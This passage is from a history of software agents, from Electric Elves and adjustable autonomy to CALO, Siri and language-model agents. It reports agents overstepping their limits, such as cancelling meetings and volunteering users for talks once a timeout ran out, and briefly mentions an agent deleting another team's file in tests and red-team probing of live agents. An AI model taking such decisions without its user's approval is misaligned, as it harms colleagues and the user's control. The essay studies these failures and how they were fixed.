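The Assistant's guesses seem to have been useful when users typed questions. But it kept no record of their skill, which was a serious weakness because it could not distinguish a beginner from someone who had written a thousand letters. Better inference about the task would not have been enough, because a program can correctly infer that someone is writing a letter without knowing whether she wants help. PEARL's players, for example, accepted its advice but still resented the interruptions.

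Poor timing is the most convincing explanation for why people disliked the Office Assistant. Microsoft had a method for estimating whether help was welcome, but shipped tips that did not use it. It also left out features that made a wrong guess less annoying, such as the window that closed by itself and the slider for asking to be left alone. The character made each mistake worse by drawing attention, and gave people something to hate. Nass's demonstration suggests that people will accept a character if they like how it behaves, as does the warm early reception of Dots reported in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

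Nobody knows whether the full Lumiere design would have succeeded. Human experts watching a user's screen had struggled to tell what the user needed, so a cautious program might have stayed silent most of the time. Many Office users would have preferred that, but a mostly silent assistant would have been hard to advertise.

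## Electric Elves: agents that dealt with colleagues

An agent that arranges meetings can waste the time of everyone invited, whereas the Office Assistant annoyed only one person when it interrupted at a bad moment. Researchers at AT&T ran into this problem by 1994 with an agent that scheduled visitors. Researchers at the University of Southern California (USC) faced it again from 2000 with Electric Elves, a team of agents that moved meetings, volunteered people for talks and ordered lunch. After some embarrassing mistakes, the USC group had its agents plan who should have control of a decision, for how long, and what to do if that person didn't answer.

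### Scheduling visitors at AT&T

*An Experiment in the Design of Software Agents* (Kautz, Selman and colleagues, 1994) describes the visitorbot, a program that took over the work of arranging visits to the AI researchers' lab at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Before that, the host had to announce the visit, find out who wanted a meeting and when, draw up a schedule without bumping the lab director, and redo it when someone's plans changed.

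The first version of the visitorbot emailed colleagues a form for their preferred times. Small editing mistakes often made the forms unreadable to the program, so a person had to step in. The program could also mishandle bounced messages and automatic holiday replies. It was meant to save the host time, but the other users objected to it altogether because it only made their lives harder.

The researchers then gave each person their own agent, a userbot, to deal with the visitorbot. The userbot opened a window on its user's screen where she could click on the times she preferred. If it couldn't find her screen or she didn't respond, it sent her the form by email. This practically eliminated the errors, and users now preferred the system to arranging visits without it. Some disliked the windows popping up, so the next version held back all but urgent messages until the user asked for them.

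Users cared about security from the start and generally refused to let a program delete their incoming mail. An agent that could only read mail would have left their inboxes full of messages between agents, so each userbot got its own address and a private folder. The userbot could, for example, keep an unlisted phone number in the folder and give it only to people in the user's address book. The agents exchanged a few fixed types of message, such as a request to choose among several times. Kautz and colleagues thought this safer than Telescript, where a message was itself a program, because checking one userbot is easier than making sure that no program arriving by email contains a virus.

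A commercial optimisation package produced the schedule easily. The researchers found it harder to choose a job that was both useful and feasible. They give no figures for how many people used the system or how much time it saved. The colleagues' complaint about the first version applies to any agent that saves its owner work by passing some of it to other people.

### An agent for each member of the group

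Electric Elves started running around the clock at USC's Information Sciences Institute on 1 June 2000. *Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes about 15 agents. Nine of them, called Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant, each represented one person.

Friday used its user's calendar, her computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS device attached to her pocket computer to estimate where she was. If she seemed unlikely to reach a meeting in time, it sent her a message asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without her. It then sent the decision to the other attendees' agents, which told their users.

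The agents also held an auction to choose the speaker for research meetings. Each user's Friday agent bid by stating whether the user was capable of giving the talk and willing to do it. For lunch meetings, the agents picked well-rated dishes and faxed the order to a restaurant. The owner of a local Subway remarked that "more and more computers are getting to order food" and wondered about marketing to them.

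The agents were written in several languages and ran on different kinds of computer. The researchers could not find an implementation of KQML, the 1990s standard for messages between agents, that worked on all of them, so they sent most KQML messages through a separate communication system. This fits the earlier complaints that KQML was a standard mainly on paper.

### Four mistakes

At first each Friday learned from its user, much like CAP, the calendar assistant at Carnegie Mellon. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, asked the user what to do, and asked whether she wanted it to make such decisions by itself in future (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, 2002). From the answers it learned two sets of rules, one for what to do and one for whether to ask first.

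Early tests went well until Friday asked a question and nobody answered. It waited indefinitely while the other participants sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday would follow its learned rule if it had no answer after five minutes. This helped, but once the system ran all day, every day, it failed in ways the researchers called dramatic:

- Milind Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from a few examples.
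- David Pynadath's agent cancelled the whole group's weekly research meeting when the time limit forced it to decide.
- One agent postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying its rule correctly.
- Tambe's agent volunteered him for a talk he did not want to give, again after the time limit ran out.

Tambe and Pynadath, who were affected by these mistakes, were two of the researchers running the project, so they were well placed to fix them.

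### Why a threshold was not enough

The MIT calendar agents acted without asking only when their confidence passed a "do-it" threshold. A high threshold might have stopped Friday from immediately cancelling the director's meeting, but Friday would then have asked Tambe, and a threshold doesn't determine what to do if he doesn't reply. Horvitz's LookOut had the same gap. Scerri and colleagues point out that it assumed a user at a workstation would respond promptly.

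The five-minute limit worked poorly because it was the same wherever the user was. The researchers later estimated that people took an average of five minutes to answer a question on their office computer, an hour on a pocket computer, and two days to decide whether to give a talk. If a user is equally likely to answer at any moment, as their calculations assumed, the chance of an answer within five minutes is about 63% in the office, 8% on the pocket computer, and less than 0.2% for the talk. Friday was therefore almost certain to decide about the talk itself, even though it had asked because the user wanted to decide.

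Waiting longer would have led to a better decision but taken up more of colleagues' time. Ten people who wait ten minutes for one answer lose 100 minutes between them. The agent that postponed a meeting almost 50 times made the opposite mistake, because each postponement caused little trouble by itself and the learned rule did not account for the nuisance of all the others.

### Planning who decides, and for how long

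In adjustable autonomy, control passes back and forth between agent and person as the situation requires. Scerri and colleagues had the agent plan these handovers in advance. Each plan, called a transfer-of-control strategy, is a sequence of steps that either give the decision to somebody, usually with a time limit, or change the arrangements with colleagues, for instance by postponing the meeting. In their notation, H(5)A means "let the human decide for up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". The plan ends as soon as whoever holds the decision makes it.

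To compare plans, the agent needs to estimate how good each party's decision would be, when the user is likely to answer, what waiting costs the group, and what it costs to postpone. For a plan to ask the user and take the decision back after time T, the expected value is:

∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_user − W(t)) dt + P(no answer by T) × (Q_agent − W(T))

P(t) is the probability density of the user answering at time t. Q_user and Q_agent are the expected values of the user's decision and the agent's decision, allowing for the harm from mistakes. W(t) is the penalty for making everyone wait until t. The integral covers the cases in which the user answers in time, and the rest of the formula covers those in which she doesn't.

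In a simplified example with invented numbers, a meeting is due to start and Ann is missing. She knows whether she is coming, so her decision is worth 40 points to the group, while her agent's guess is worth 10. In any five minutes, she answers her agent with probability 0.6 if she is in her office and 0.1 if she is out with her pocket computer. Keeping everyone in the meeting room for five minutes loses the group 4 points. Postponing the meeting by 15 minutes loses it 5 points, but people can go back to work, and Ann gets three more five-minute periods to answer.

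| Plan | Ann in her office | Ann out |
|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, decide | 24.0 | 9.0 |
| Ask, wait 5 minutes, postpone by 15, decide | 33.2 | 11.8 |
| Postpone by 15 minutes, ask, decide | 33.1 | 13.1 |

For example, if Ann is in her office, asking and then deciding is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 − 4 = 24. If the agent postpones first, the chance that she answers in the next 15 minutes is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, so the plan is worth 0.936 × 40 + 0.064 × 10 − 5, or about 33.1.

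If Ann is in her office, asking before postponing is slightly better, because she will often answer in time to start the meeting. If she is out, the agent should postpone first, since there is little point in making everyone wait. But suppose the meeting is a lecture with a full room, and postponing it carries a 20-point penalty. With Ann out, both plans that involve postponing then have a negative value, so the agent should decide at once.

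The real agents did this with a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability and value of each possible result of each action. For every meeting, Friday considered about 2,800 possible situations, which differed in details such as the time, the user's location and whether the meeting had already moved. It calculated the best action in each one, taking into account what might happen next. In one plan that Chalupsky and colleagues describe, the agent asks the user five minutes before the meeting, waits if she has not arrived when it should start, and postpones it by 15 minutes if she is still missing five minutes later. Each further postponement carried a larger penalty, which in effect ruled out a fourth.

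The researchers also found that an agent asks its user most often when postponing would do moderate harm, because it then needs her judgement. When postponing would do little harm, the agent can go ahead without bothering her, and when it would do a lot, the agent can be confident that it shouldn't postpone.

In their estimates for a small meeting with the user in her office, asking her and then deciding scored 41.9, deciding at once scored 14.8, and waiting indefinitely for her answer scored −277. If she was away from the department, waiting indefinitely scored about −60 million. That figure is so extreme because the estimates assume that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, which it can't do for long in an office, because people eventually leave. The ranking is still believable, because the first agents had left people in a meeting room with no answer.

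### Seven months in the office

According to Scerri and colleagues, the agents never repeated any of the four serious mistakes after the planning method replaced the learned rules. They still made small mistakes, typically asking a few minutes earlier than necessary. People in the group rarely emailed each other about being late, because the agents passed on the news.

Chalupsky and colleagues report that the agents monitored 1,128 meetings. The group rescheduled 285 of these, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. Scerri and colleagues count nearly 700 monitored meetings between June and December 2000 and say that most users had about half of their meetings delayed, so the two papers probably counted different things. The agents settled six of eight auctions to choose a speaker without human help. The winner of the 27 July auction had bid as willing to give the talk but not capable of giving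 it.

The auctions also showed that an elaborate method isn't always worth using. Roughly the same bids came in every week and the meetings were alike, so the best plan hardly changed. The researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code and got nearly the same closing times on the records of past auctions.

These are good results for 2000, but they come from about ten people in a research group studying its own system. Nobody compared the group with a similar one that had no agents. The values the agents assigned to other people's time were also the researchers' estimates.

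Users changed their habits as well. Some came to meetings a minute or two early so that their agent would not treat them as late and postpone the meeting. Jaron Lanier had warned that people would adjust themselves to fit their agents, and this was a mild case. Users also felt they had less privacy, because their agents continually posted their whereabouts on a web page.

Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) drew lessons about privacy, autonomy and social norms from the project in a retrospective also titled *Electric Elves*. The project was meant to study how agents coordinate with each other, and these issues came up unexpectedly. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm or near harm from AI, reproduces the opening of the retrospective under the heading "Machine Personal Assistants Failed to Maintain Social Norms".

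The idea was harder to transfer to another organisation. The office agents needed detailed access to people's calendars, so the wider project instead built travel-monitoring agents for DARPA, the American defence research agency. *Beyond the elves* (Knoblock, Ambite and colleagues, 2008) says that things at DARPA "did not go exactly as planned".

### An answer to the call to arms

Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb rules, which stop a planner from damaging what the user wants left alone, were designed for an agent that knew exactly what each action would do, but Friday could not even be sure where its user was. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2001) responded to Weld and Etzioni's call to arms with safety rules for an agent that can rely only on probabilities.

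A user can forbid a situation, forbid an action in a situation, require a situation or require an action. Some people at USC forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. Others forbade them to act without asking when, for example, the user was in her office at meeting time and knew she would answer.

A forbidden action or situation must have zero probability of occurring. The planning algorithm enforces this by working backwards. For example, if a meeting must never take place at noon, the agent can't postpone an 11:45 meeting by 15 minutes. If every action in a situation is forbidden, the algorithm also forbids that situation and any earlier action that might lead to it. The agent then picks the plan with the highest expected value among those that remain. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm obeys the rules.

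This removes one of the main limits of Weld and Etzioni's scheme, the need to know for certain what an action will do. But the agent's model still has to include everything that could happen. If it omits the chance that a restaurant misreads a fax, the agent will treat that as impossible and the proof won't guard against it. The rules also protect only what the user thought to mention. To test the method, the researchers pooled all the users' constraints. The resulting ten ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 situations for a meeting. No single user had been willing or able to supply that many, much as participants in Yan's 2026 experiment mostly chose "ask" when they had to set rules for an assistant.

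An agent can fill some of the gaps by asking about them. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider an agent that can't do its job without side effects that it doesn't know are safe. Their algorithm asks the user about as few of these side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that there isn't one, but it still needs somebody to answer its questions.

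### Agents that work while their users are away

Language-model agents that run for hours meet the same problem whenever their user is away. A permission prompt with no time limit makes the agent wait indefinitely, which was the worst-scoring plan in the USC group's estimates. Scerri and colleagues showed that an agent should leave the decision with its user for good if the harm from waiting does not accelerate and the user remains equally likely to answer at any moment. Waiting is usually fine for a coding agent on one person's project, where a question left unanswered overnight delays only that person's work, but the same prompt is a bad design if six colleagues need the result by noon.

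Claude Code's auto mode has a simple transfer plan. It hands control back to the user after its reviewing model has blocked a set number of actions, whether the user is at their desk or asleep and whether or not the delay matters. The USC auctions suggest that a fixed rule can be good enough when the situation hardly varies. It suits a general assistant less well. One of OpenAI's dots, for example, might be waiting for approval of both a dinner order, which is useless after an hour or two, and a refund claim, which can wait until tomorrow.

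Research on drones also used the calculated kind of plan. *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination* (Scerri, Sycara and Tambe, 2004) describes a mobile agent that carries the plan around a large group of drones overseen by only a few people. The agent either gets a person's input or makes the decision itself. The published rules for today's commercial assistants are mostly simpler, such as always requiring approval for certain actions or returning control to a person after a set number of problems.

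Researchers only partly know how well language models judge when to ask. Anthropic's study of Claude Code left open whether the agent stops at the right moments. In OpenAI's simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol judged this badly until it had a written policy, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did much better without one. Those tests measure whether an agent asks before doing something risky. They don't cover how it should act when it gets no answer, which is where Friday went wrong.

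Agents can also harm other people, like the team whose file an agent deleted in one of Gray Swan's tests. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sahil and colleagues tried to provoke failures in agents that ran in a live laboratory with lasting memory, email accounts and access to the chat service Discord. Their setting is closer to the USC office than a coding test is, but deliberate attacks can't show how much of colleagues' time such agents would take up in an ordinary week.

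That burden is easy to overlook because it can be spread over many small requests. Suppose an agent saves its user ten minutes by asking eight colleagues to fill in a two-minute form. The colleagues lose sixteen minutes in total. Friday's calculation would have counted both the gain and the loss, since the USC agents were designed to do what was best for the whole group. There is less reason to design a personal assistant that people buy for themselves to count the sixteen minutes, and its user may never hear about them. An employer could require its staff's agents to count colleagues' time, but an agent that writes to strangers would need some other limit, perhaps a cap on how many people it may contact before checking with its user.

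## Why the research programme stalled

Electric Elves worked well for about ten people, several of whom had built it, but the wider project then struggled to take the idea to DARPA. Few agents of the 1990s got further. Researchers were already arguing about why before the decade ended, and they proposed causes ranging from hand-written vocabularies to hype. Language-model agents make it possible to test these explanations, because they removed some of the old obstacles but not others.

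### Forecasts and results

In 1994 the British market research company Ovum published a report called "Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software". *Applying Agent Technology*, by Jennings and Wooldridge, reproduces its forecast that annual sales of agent software would grow from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion in 2000, roughly doubling every year.

In 1999, Nwana and Ndumu of British Telecom's laboratories wrote in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* that it was still unclear who would make money from agents, or how. Most of the start-ups they named were losing money, including Firefly and the shopping service Jango. Companies mostly used agents to make some other service more attractive, and Nwana and Ndumu wondered whether there would ever be a true agent product. Nwana had been much more hopeful in 1996, when he wrote that a company that ignored agents "may be committing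 commercial hara-kiri". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen quote this line and suggest that it may have applied better to the companies that invested in agents.

In a more modest prediction, archived by Elon University, Pattie Maes told *Wired* in 1995 that her learning mail agent would probably become a product within two years. Two years later her company, Firefly, was recommending music and films. Ordinary mail programs did eventually use learning, first in spam filters and then in Gmail's Priority Inbox, which from 2010 predicted which messages each user would want to see first. These features sort mail but don't accept meetings on the user's behalf.

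Research on software agents did not collapse, but the effort to turn it into a general assistant that ordinary people used stalled. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen counted Google Scholar results for "software agents" and found 463 from 1990–94, 6,320 from 1995–99 and 15,700 from 2000–04. The count peaked at 16,700 in 2005–09 and was still 13,700 in 2020–24. These figures include duplicates and passing mentions, and computer science as a whole grew over the period, so a steady count means a shrinking share of the field.

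Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, complained that there was much research and talk about agents but few real-world implementations. A few months later McBurney and Luck (2007), in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, replied that agent technologies were everywhere. Companies did use programs they called agents, usually to do one job with data the company controlled. The car rental firm Hertz, for example, used one to filter the equivalent of 28,000 spreadsheets of price information down to the changes its managers needed to see. But Hendler's complaint holds for the agents that were supposed to run errands for anyone with a computer.

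### What survived under other names

After the Internet Softbot, Etzioni's group built smaller agents that each did one job on the web. MetaCrawler, from 1995, sent a query to several search engines at once, removed the duplicates and merged the results into one list. It needed a separate wrapper for each of its nine engines. As it became popular, it cost more to run, and the university licensed it to a local company, Go2Net.

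Ahoy!, from 1996, searched for people's home pages. It learned how each institution arranged its web addresses, such as a department putting each person's page in a folder with their name. It could then guess the address of a page that no search engine had listed. In the group's tests, Ahoy! ranked the right page first in 74% of searches. AltaVista, a leading search engine, ranked it first in 23% and included it somewhere in its results in 58%.

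Everyone but their builders regarded these softbots as search engines. Their advantage also depended on other search engines each covering only part of the web and ranking results poorly. Google, founded in 1998, ranked pages much better by using the links between them, and most people then had little reason to consult nine engines at once.

Firefly grew out of Ringo, an MIT program that began recommending music by email in 1994. Users rated musicians from 1 to 7. Ringo measured how similar each pair of users' ratings were, then predicted a rating from those of people with similar tastes:

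predicted rating = sum of (similarity × rating) ÷ sum of similarities

Suppose two listeners have rated a band that Ann has never heard. One, whose similarity to Ann is 0.9, gave it a 7, and the other, whose similarity is 0.6, gave it a 4. The prediction for Ann is (0.9 × 7 + 0.6 × 4) ÷ 1.5 = 5.8, so Ringo would probably recommend the band.

Unlike the Softbot, Ringo needed no handwritten models, because its users supplied all its knowledge by rating what they liked and disliked. A bad recommendation wasted a few minutes of the listener's time. Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998 and closed its website the following year, but online shops and film services made this kind of recommender so common that hardly anyone now thinks of it as an agent.

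The theory of how several agents cooperate, bargain and compete survived as an academic field. Vizzari, who works in the field, notes in *Agents have come a long way…* that its main conference reached its 24th edition in 2025. He regrets that the field's results have had less impact than those of other areas of AI, and thinks Hendler "had a point". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen report that Ora Lassila, who co-wrote the Semantic Web proposal, suggested that researchers avoided the term "artificial intelligence" at the time because it had a bad reputation. That could explain why historians of AI overlooked the agents, but it doesn't explain why users didn't adopt them.

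### Knowledge written by hand, for a web made for people

Nwana and Ndumu explained the difficulty with a trip from a town near London to a city on the American East Coast. A travel agent program would have to do the following:

- find out which airlines, railways and hotels had information online
- exchange messages with their systems
- agree with them on what the words in those messages meant
- get answers out of old databases that nobody had designed for this
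- plan the journey so that the parts fitted together
- watch for strikes, storms and traffic that might spoil the plan

Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers were handling only the planning adequately, largely with methods from before 1994. Most of the rest still depended on people writing the directories, the definitions and the connecting software by hand. A program that didn't know the user was planning a trip could not be sure what even a phrase like "first leg" meant. Nwana and Ndumu accused their colleagues of escapism for writing papers about negotiation and the logic of belief while treating shared vocabularies as a side issue.

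The web made this harder. A program had to separate the information on a page from its formatting, and start again whenever the page changed. ShopBot had automated some of this for shops, and its commercial successor, Jango, had more than 300 wrappers. But Etzioni's group wanted an agent that would act as a reference librarian for the whole web, which would have needed thousands of wrappers. They counted 600 online bookshops alone.

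The Semantic Web was supposed to solve the problem by having sites label their own information. In *Agents and the Semantic Web*, Hendler (2001) recalls a speaker saying that agents doing complex jobs on the web were still far off because the infrastructure didn't exist. Hendler agreed about the infrastructure but thought the speaker was too pessimistic, since a standard language for web vocabularies was on its way. That language, OWL, became an official standard in 2004, but in 2007 Hendler was asking where the agents were.

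OWL's fate suggests that a common language was not enough. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen attribute the failure of Semantic Web agents mainly to their dependence on formal logic and their lack of modern language processing. They add that OWL fitted poorly with ordinary databases. Like the Softbot, it did not treat missing facts as false, which was awkward for developers who only needed to know whether they could sell a seat.

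### Weak assistants and better search engines

The calendar assistant CAP was wrong too often to act alone. Nwana and Ndumu saw a deeper problem with assistants that learned by watching. For a simple task, the user hardly needed a program that modelled her. For a complex one, such as using an unfamiliar operating system, the assistant needed to know what she was trying to do and where people usually went wrong, almost like a private tutor, and nobody had built a good enough automatic tutor. Nwana and Ndumu thought researchers had quietly given up on the original idea and settled for agents that kept a simple profile of the user's interests.

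Whether such an agent was worth using also depended on the alternatives. Suppose a user needs t minutes to do a job herself and s minutes to instruct the agent and check its work. The agent makes a mistake with probability e, and each mistake costs her m minutes. On average it saves her time if:

t − s > e × m

In an invented example, finding a supplier takes 20 minutes by hand and 3 minutes with an agent, but one in five of the agent's answers is wrong and wastes half an hour. The agent saves 17 minutes per search and its errors lose 6 on average, so it is well worth using. If a better search engine cuts the manual search to 5 minutes, the agent saves only 2 minutes and still loses 6, so it is no longer worth using even though it works as well as before.

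Search engines did improve like this from the late 1990s. They also left the choice to the user, who could skip a bad result at a glance. This explanation works well for search tasks, which were much of what the Softbot's successors did, but less well for arranging a meeting or an itinerary, since a search engine could find flights but could not combine them into a trip.

Some critics blamed the stall on neglect of users. Nwana and Ndumu found almost no studies of what people thought of particular agents, and called this "truly worrying". Better design would have helped, because making an agent easier to instruct and correct lowers both s and m. But it would not have made CAP's predictions more accurate, and Electric Elves needed two rounds of redesign even though its users were its own researchers.

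### Owners with no reason to open up

Nwana and Ndumu assumed in their travel example that airlines and hotels would gain by dealing with the traveller's agent. The CD shops that blocked BargainFinder had seen no such gain. A reader's comment on The Noisy Channel's *Is SOA Enabling Intelligent Agents* (2008) extends the point to databases in general, arguing that, with rare exceptions, their owners had not worked out how to make money from giving others access and so had no reason to present the contents in a form agents could use. The blogger agreed that it was hard to see who would do this work, at least outside large companies.

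The spread of Schema.org's labels is good evidence that incentives mattered. Search engines use the labels, so a shop that adds them to its prices and reviews may get a more attractive entry in the results. Many site owners added them once doing so brought visitors.

Being refused access probably mattered less for agents that worked inside an organisation. Nobody at USC could have blocked Friday from reading its user's calendar, and CAP had all the access it needed. Those agents stayed small for other reasons.

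### Hype, poor engineering and the crash

In *Pitfalls of Agent-Oriented Development* (1998), Wooldridge and Jennings described how projects went wrong, after a decade of building multi-agent systems. Managers read forecasts like Ovum's $2.6 billion and started projects with no clear goal except to have agents, so nobody could tell whether a project was failing until it collapsed.

Developers made their own mistakes. Many overloaded their agents with experimental planners and theorem provers, although Etzioni advised making something useful first and adding intelligence later. Wooldridge and Jennings reported that almost every project they had come across spent a significant part of its budget on writing basic software for passing messages, which often left little time to work on the agents. They compared a good system to raisin bread, with the agent-specific parts as the raisins and ordinary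 software as the bread.

Prototypes also gave a false sense of progress. Developers could fairly easily get a few agents to do something on one computer. On a real network, the agents could end up waiting for each other forever, and the number of possible interactions grew quickly as agents were added. A system of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might communicate, which is 10 pairs for five agents and 190 for twenty.

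Wooldridge and Jennings admitted that their evidence was anecdotal. Their account explains wasted money and failed projects well, but poor engineering is common in new fields, including ones that succeed. They also wrote that there was no evidence of any agent system that developers could not have built just as easily without agent techniques. If so, better project management would have made the software more reliable, but would not necessarily have given developers a reason to call it an agent.

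Hype and loose definitions are even less convincing as main causes, because both persist today and haven't stopped developers from using agents. In December 2024 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, predicted that business applications would "collapse" in the age of agents, and people still argue about what counts as an agent. Exaggeration in the 1990s probably made the disappointment worse by raising expectations that no program could meet.

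The trouble started before the stock market crash that began in March 2000. AT&T had closed PersonaLink in 1996, Microsoft had closed Firefly's website in 1999, and Nwana and Ndumu had published their gloomy review that same year. The crash may well have made it harder to fund a second attempt. But Google and Amazon grew through it, so a web service could survive if enough people wanted it.

### CALO and Siri

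The American government did pay for a second attempt, CALO (the Cognitive Assistant that Learns and Organizes), which DARPA funded from 2003 to 2008. SRI International, a research institute in California, led about 300 researchers from some 25 organisations, at a cost of around $150 million. They wanted an assistant for office workers that would learn on the job to sort mail by project, schedule meetings and prepare documents for them, and pick out the tasks people had agreed to. To measure the learning, evaluators put questions about the user's work to CALO and to a version that had not learned, then compared the answers.

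CALO showed that many kinds of learning could work together in one assistant. It never became a product, but its best-known offshoot, Siri, did. SRI set up Siri as a separate company in 2007, and the company released its iPhone app in February 2010. Apple bought the company two months later and built Siri into its phones in October 2011. Two of Siri's founders came directly from the agent research of the 1990s. Adam Cheyer had built systems at SRI in which a facilitator passed requests between agents, and Tom Gruber had worked on shared vocabularies at Stanford.

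The original Siri handled a request by fitting it to the model its developers had written for that subject. The restaurant model, for example, had fields for the number of people, the location and the time. When a user asked for a table for two near her office at seven, Siri filled in these fields, asked for anything missing and passed the result to a booking service. It could use about 40 web services this way. But it could not handle a request for a restaurant with no stairs at the entrance unless someone had included stairs in the model.

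Siri had advantages over the Softbot. It could recognise speech, it ran on a phone that could detect its own location, and by 2010 restaurants, cinemas and taxi firms took bookings online. But Siri still needed a handmade model for every kind of request. When Apple opened Siri to outside apps in 2016, it allowed only a short list of tasks, such as sending messages, making payments and booking rides.

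Apple's caution might explain some of this, but Amazon got a similar result with the opposite approach. It let outside developers add "skills" to its assistant Alexa, and by 2019 they had written more than 100,000. Each skill still needed its own list of possible requests, and people kept using Alexa mostly for music, timers and simple questions. This suggests that more money, better learning and more connected services could not make up for the lack of general language ability.

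### What language models removed

Nwana and Ndumu listed requests that a really useful information agent should be able to handle, some of them borrowed from other writers. One was to find the date in February when the user had lunch with John. Another was to summarise the mail from Bob and present the summary when the user had a 15-minute gap. The hardest was to write a report on the latest financial results of a company's six main competitors, spending no more than £400 on access to sources. In 1999 they knew of virtually no system that could do such things, and thought the Softbot of 1994 was still the state of the art.

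A language-model agent with access to the user's mail and calendar can now do the first two and write the report. The table covers the problems from the trip to America.

| Problem in 1999 | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Finding services | The agent can search the web and read what it finds |
| Exchanging messages | It can learn a service's format from the documentation |
| Agreeing on terms | It can work out most meanings from the context |
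| Using old software | It can write connecting code or operate the screen |
| Planning | It can plan for almost any task, but without a guarantee |
| Watching for changes | It can read news and notices written for people |

Apart from planning, these obstacles were largely the same problem. The information agents needed existed, but people had written it for other people. Researchers in the 1990s had to translate it for software one service at a time, so progress on planning alone did little good. Language models made most of that translation unnecessary.

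Other obstacles remain. Amazon blocks Meta's agent much as the CD shops blocked BargainFinder. Agents still make mistakes when they act alone, and users stop reading the permission requests that are supposed to catch those mistakes. People have adopted language-model agents anyway, so these obstacles alone were probably not enough to stop the agents of the 1990s. But they do affect what people use agents for. If one large shop refuses a shopping agent, the agent can become much less useful, whatever language model it runs on.

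Coding agents come closest to allowing a fair comparison between the 1990s and today. Rodney, the Softbot's predecessor, ran Unix commands, and Claude Code does the same on systems that have changed little since. Neither needs a shop's permission, and both work almost entirely with material that programs can read. But Rodney could use only the commands its builders had described, whereas Claude Code takes requests in English and can write new programs. The ability to handle language and code therefore looks like the decisive difference. Programmers can also test an agent's work and usually undo it, which may help explain why agents became everyday tools for them early on.

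### Other things that changed

The comparison between Rodney and Claude Code is still not controlled, because computers became vastly more powerful in the intervening thirty years and language models could not exist without that power. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. The fastest supercomputer of 1997 could do roughly 10¹² a second, so it would have needed more than 9,000 years. The training text would also have been hard to find, because much of it comes from the web, which people had barely begun to write. A better-run research programme therefore could not have supplied the missing language ability.

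Agents in the 1990s also had fewer online services and payment systems to use. In 1999 many hotels and restaurants could not take a booking from a program, and few people carried a device that stored a payment card. Today's language models could have read the Softbot's web pages in 1999, but they would have had much less to do there. Siri and Alexa had the services and payments and still remained narrow, which suggests that these were not enough on their own. The opposite case, a capable language model in a world without online services, has never existed. Coding agents come closest, because they can do useful work without buying or booking anything.

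Of the explanations for the stall, low accuracy is the hardest to separate from the programs' inability to understand language. CAP predicted a meeting's location from a few calendar fields, such as who was coming and how long it would last. It could not read the email in which two people had agreed to meet in the café. An assistant that reads the email doesn't have to guess, so some of what looked like weak learning in 1994 was probably missing information.
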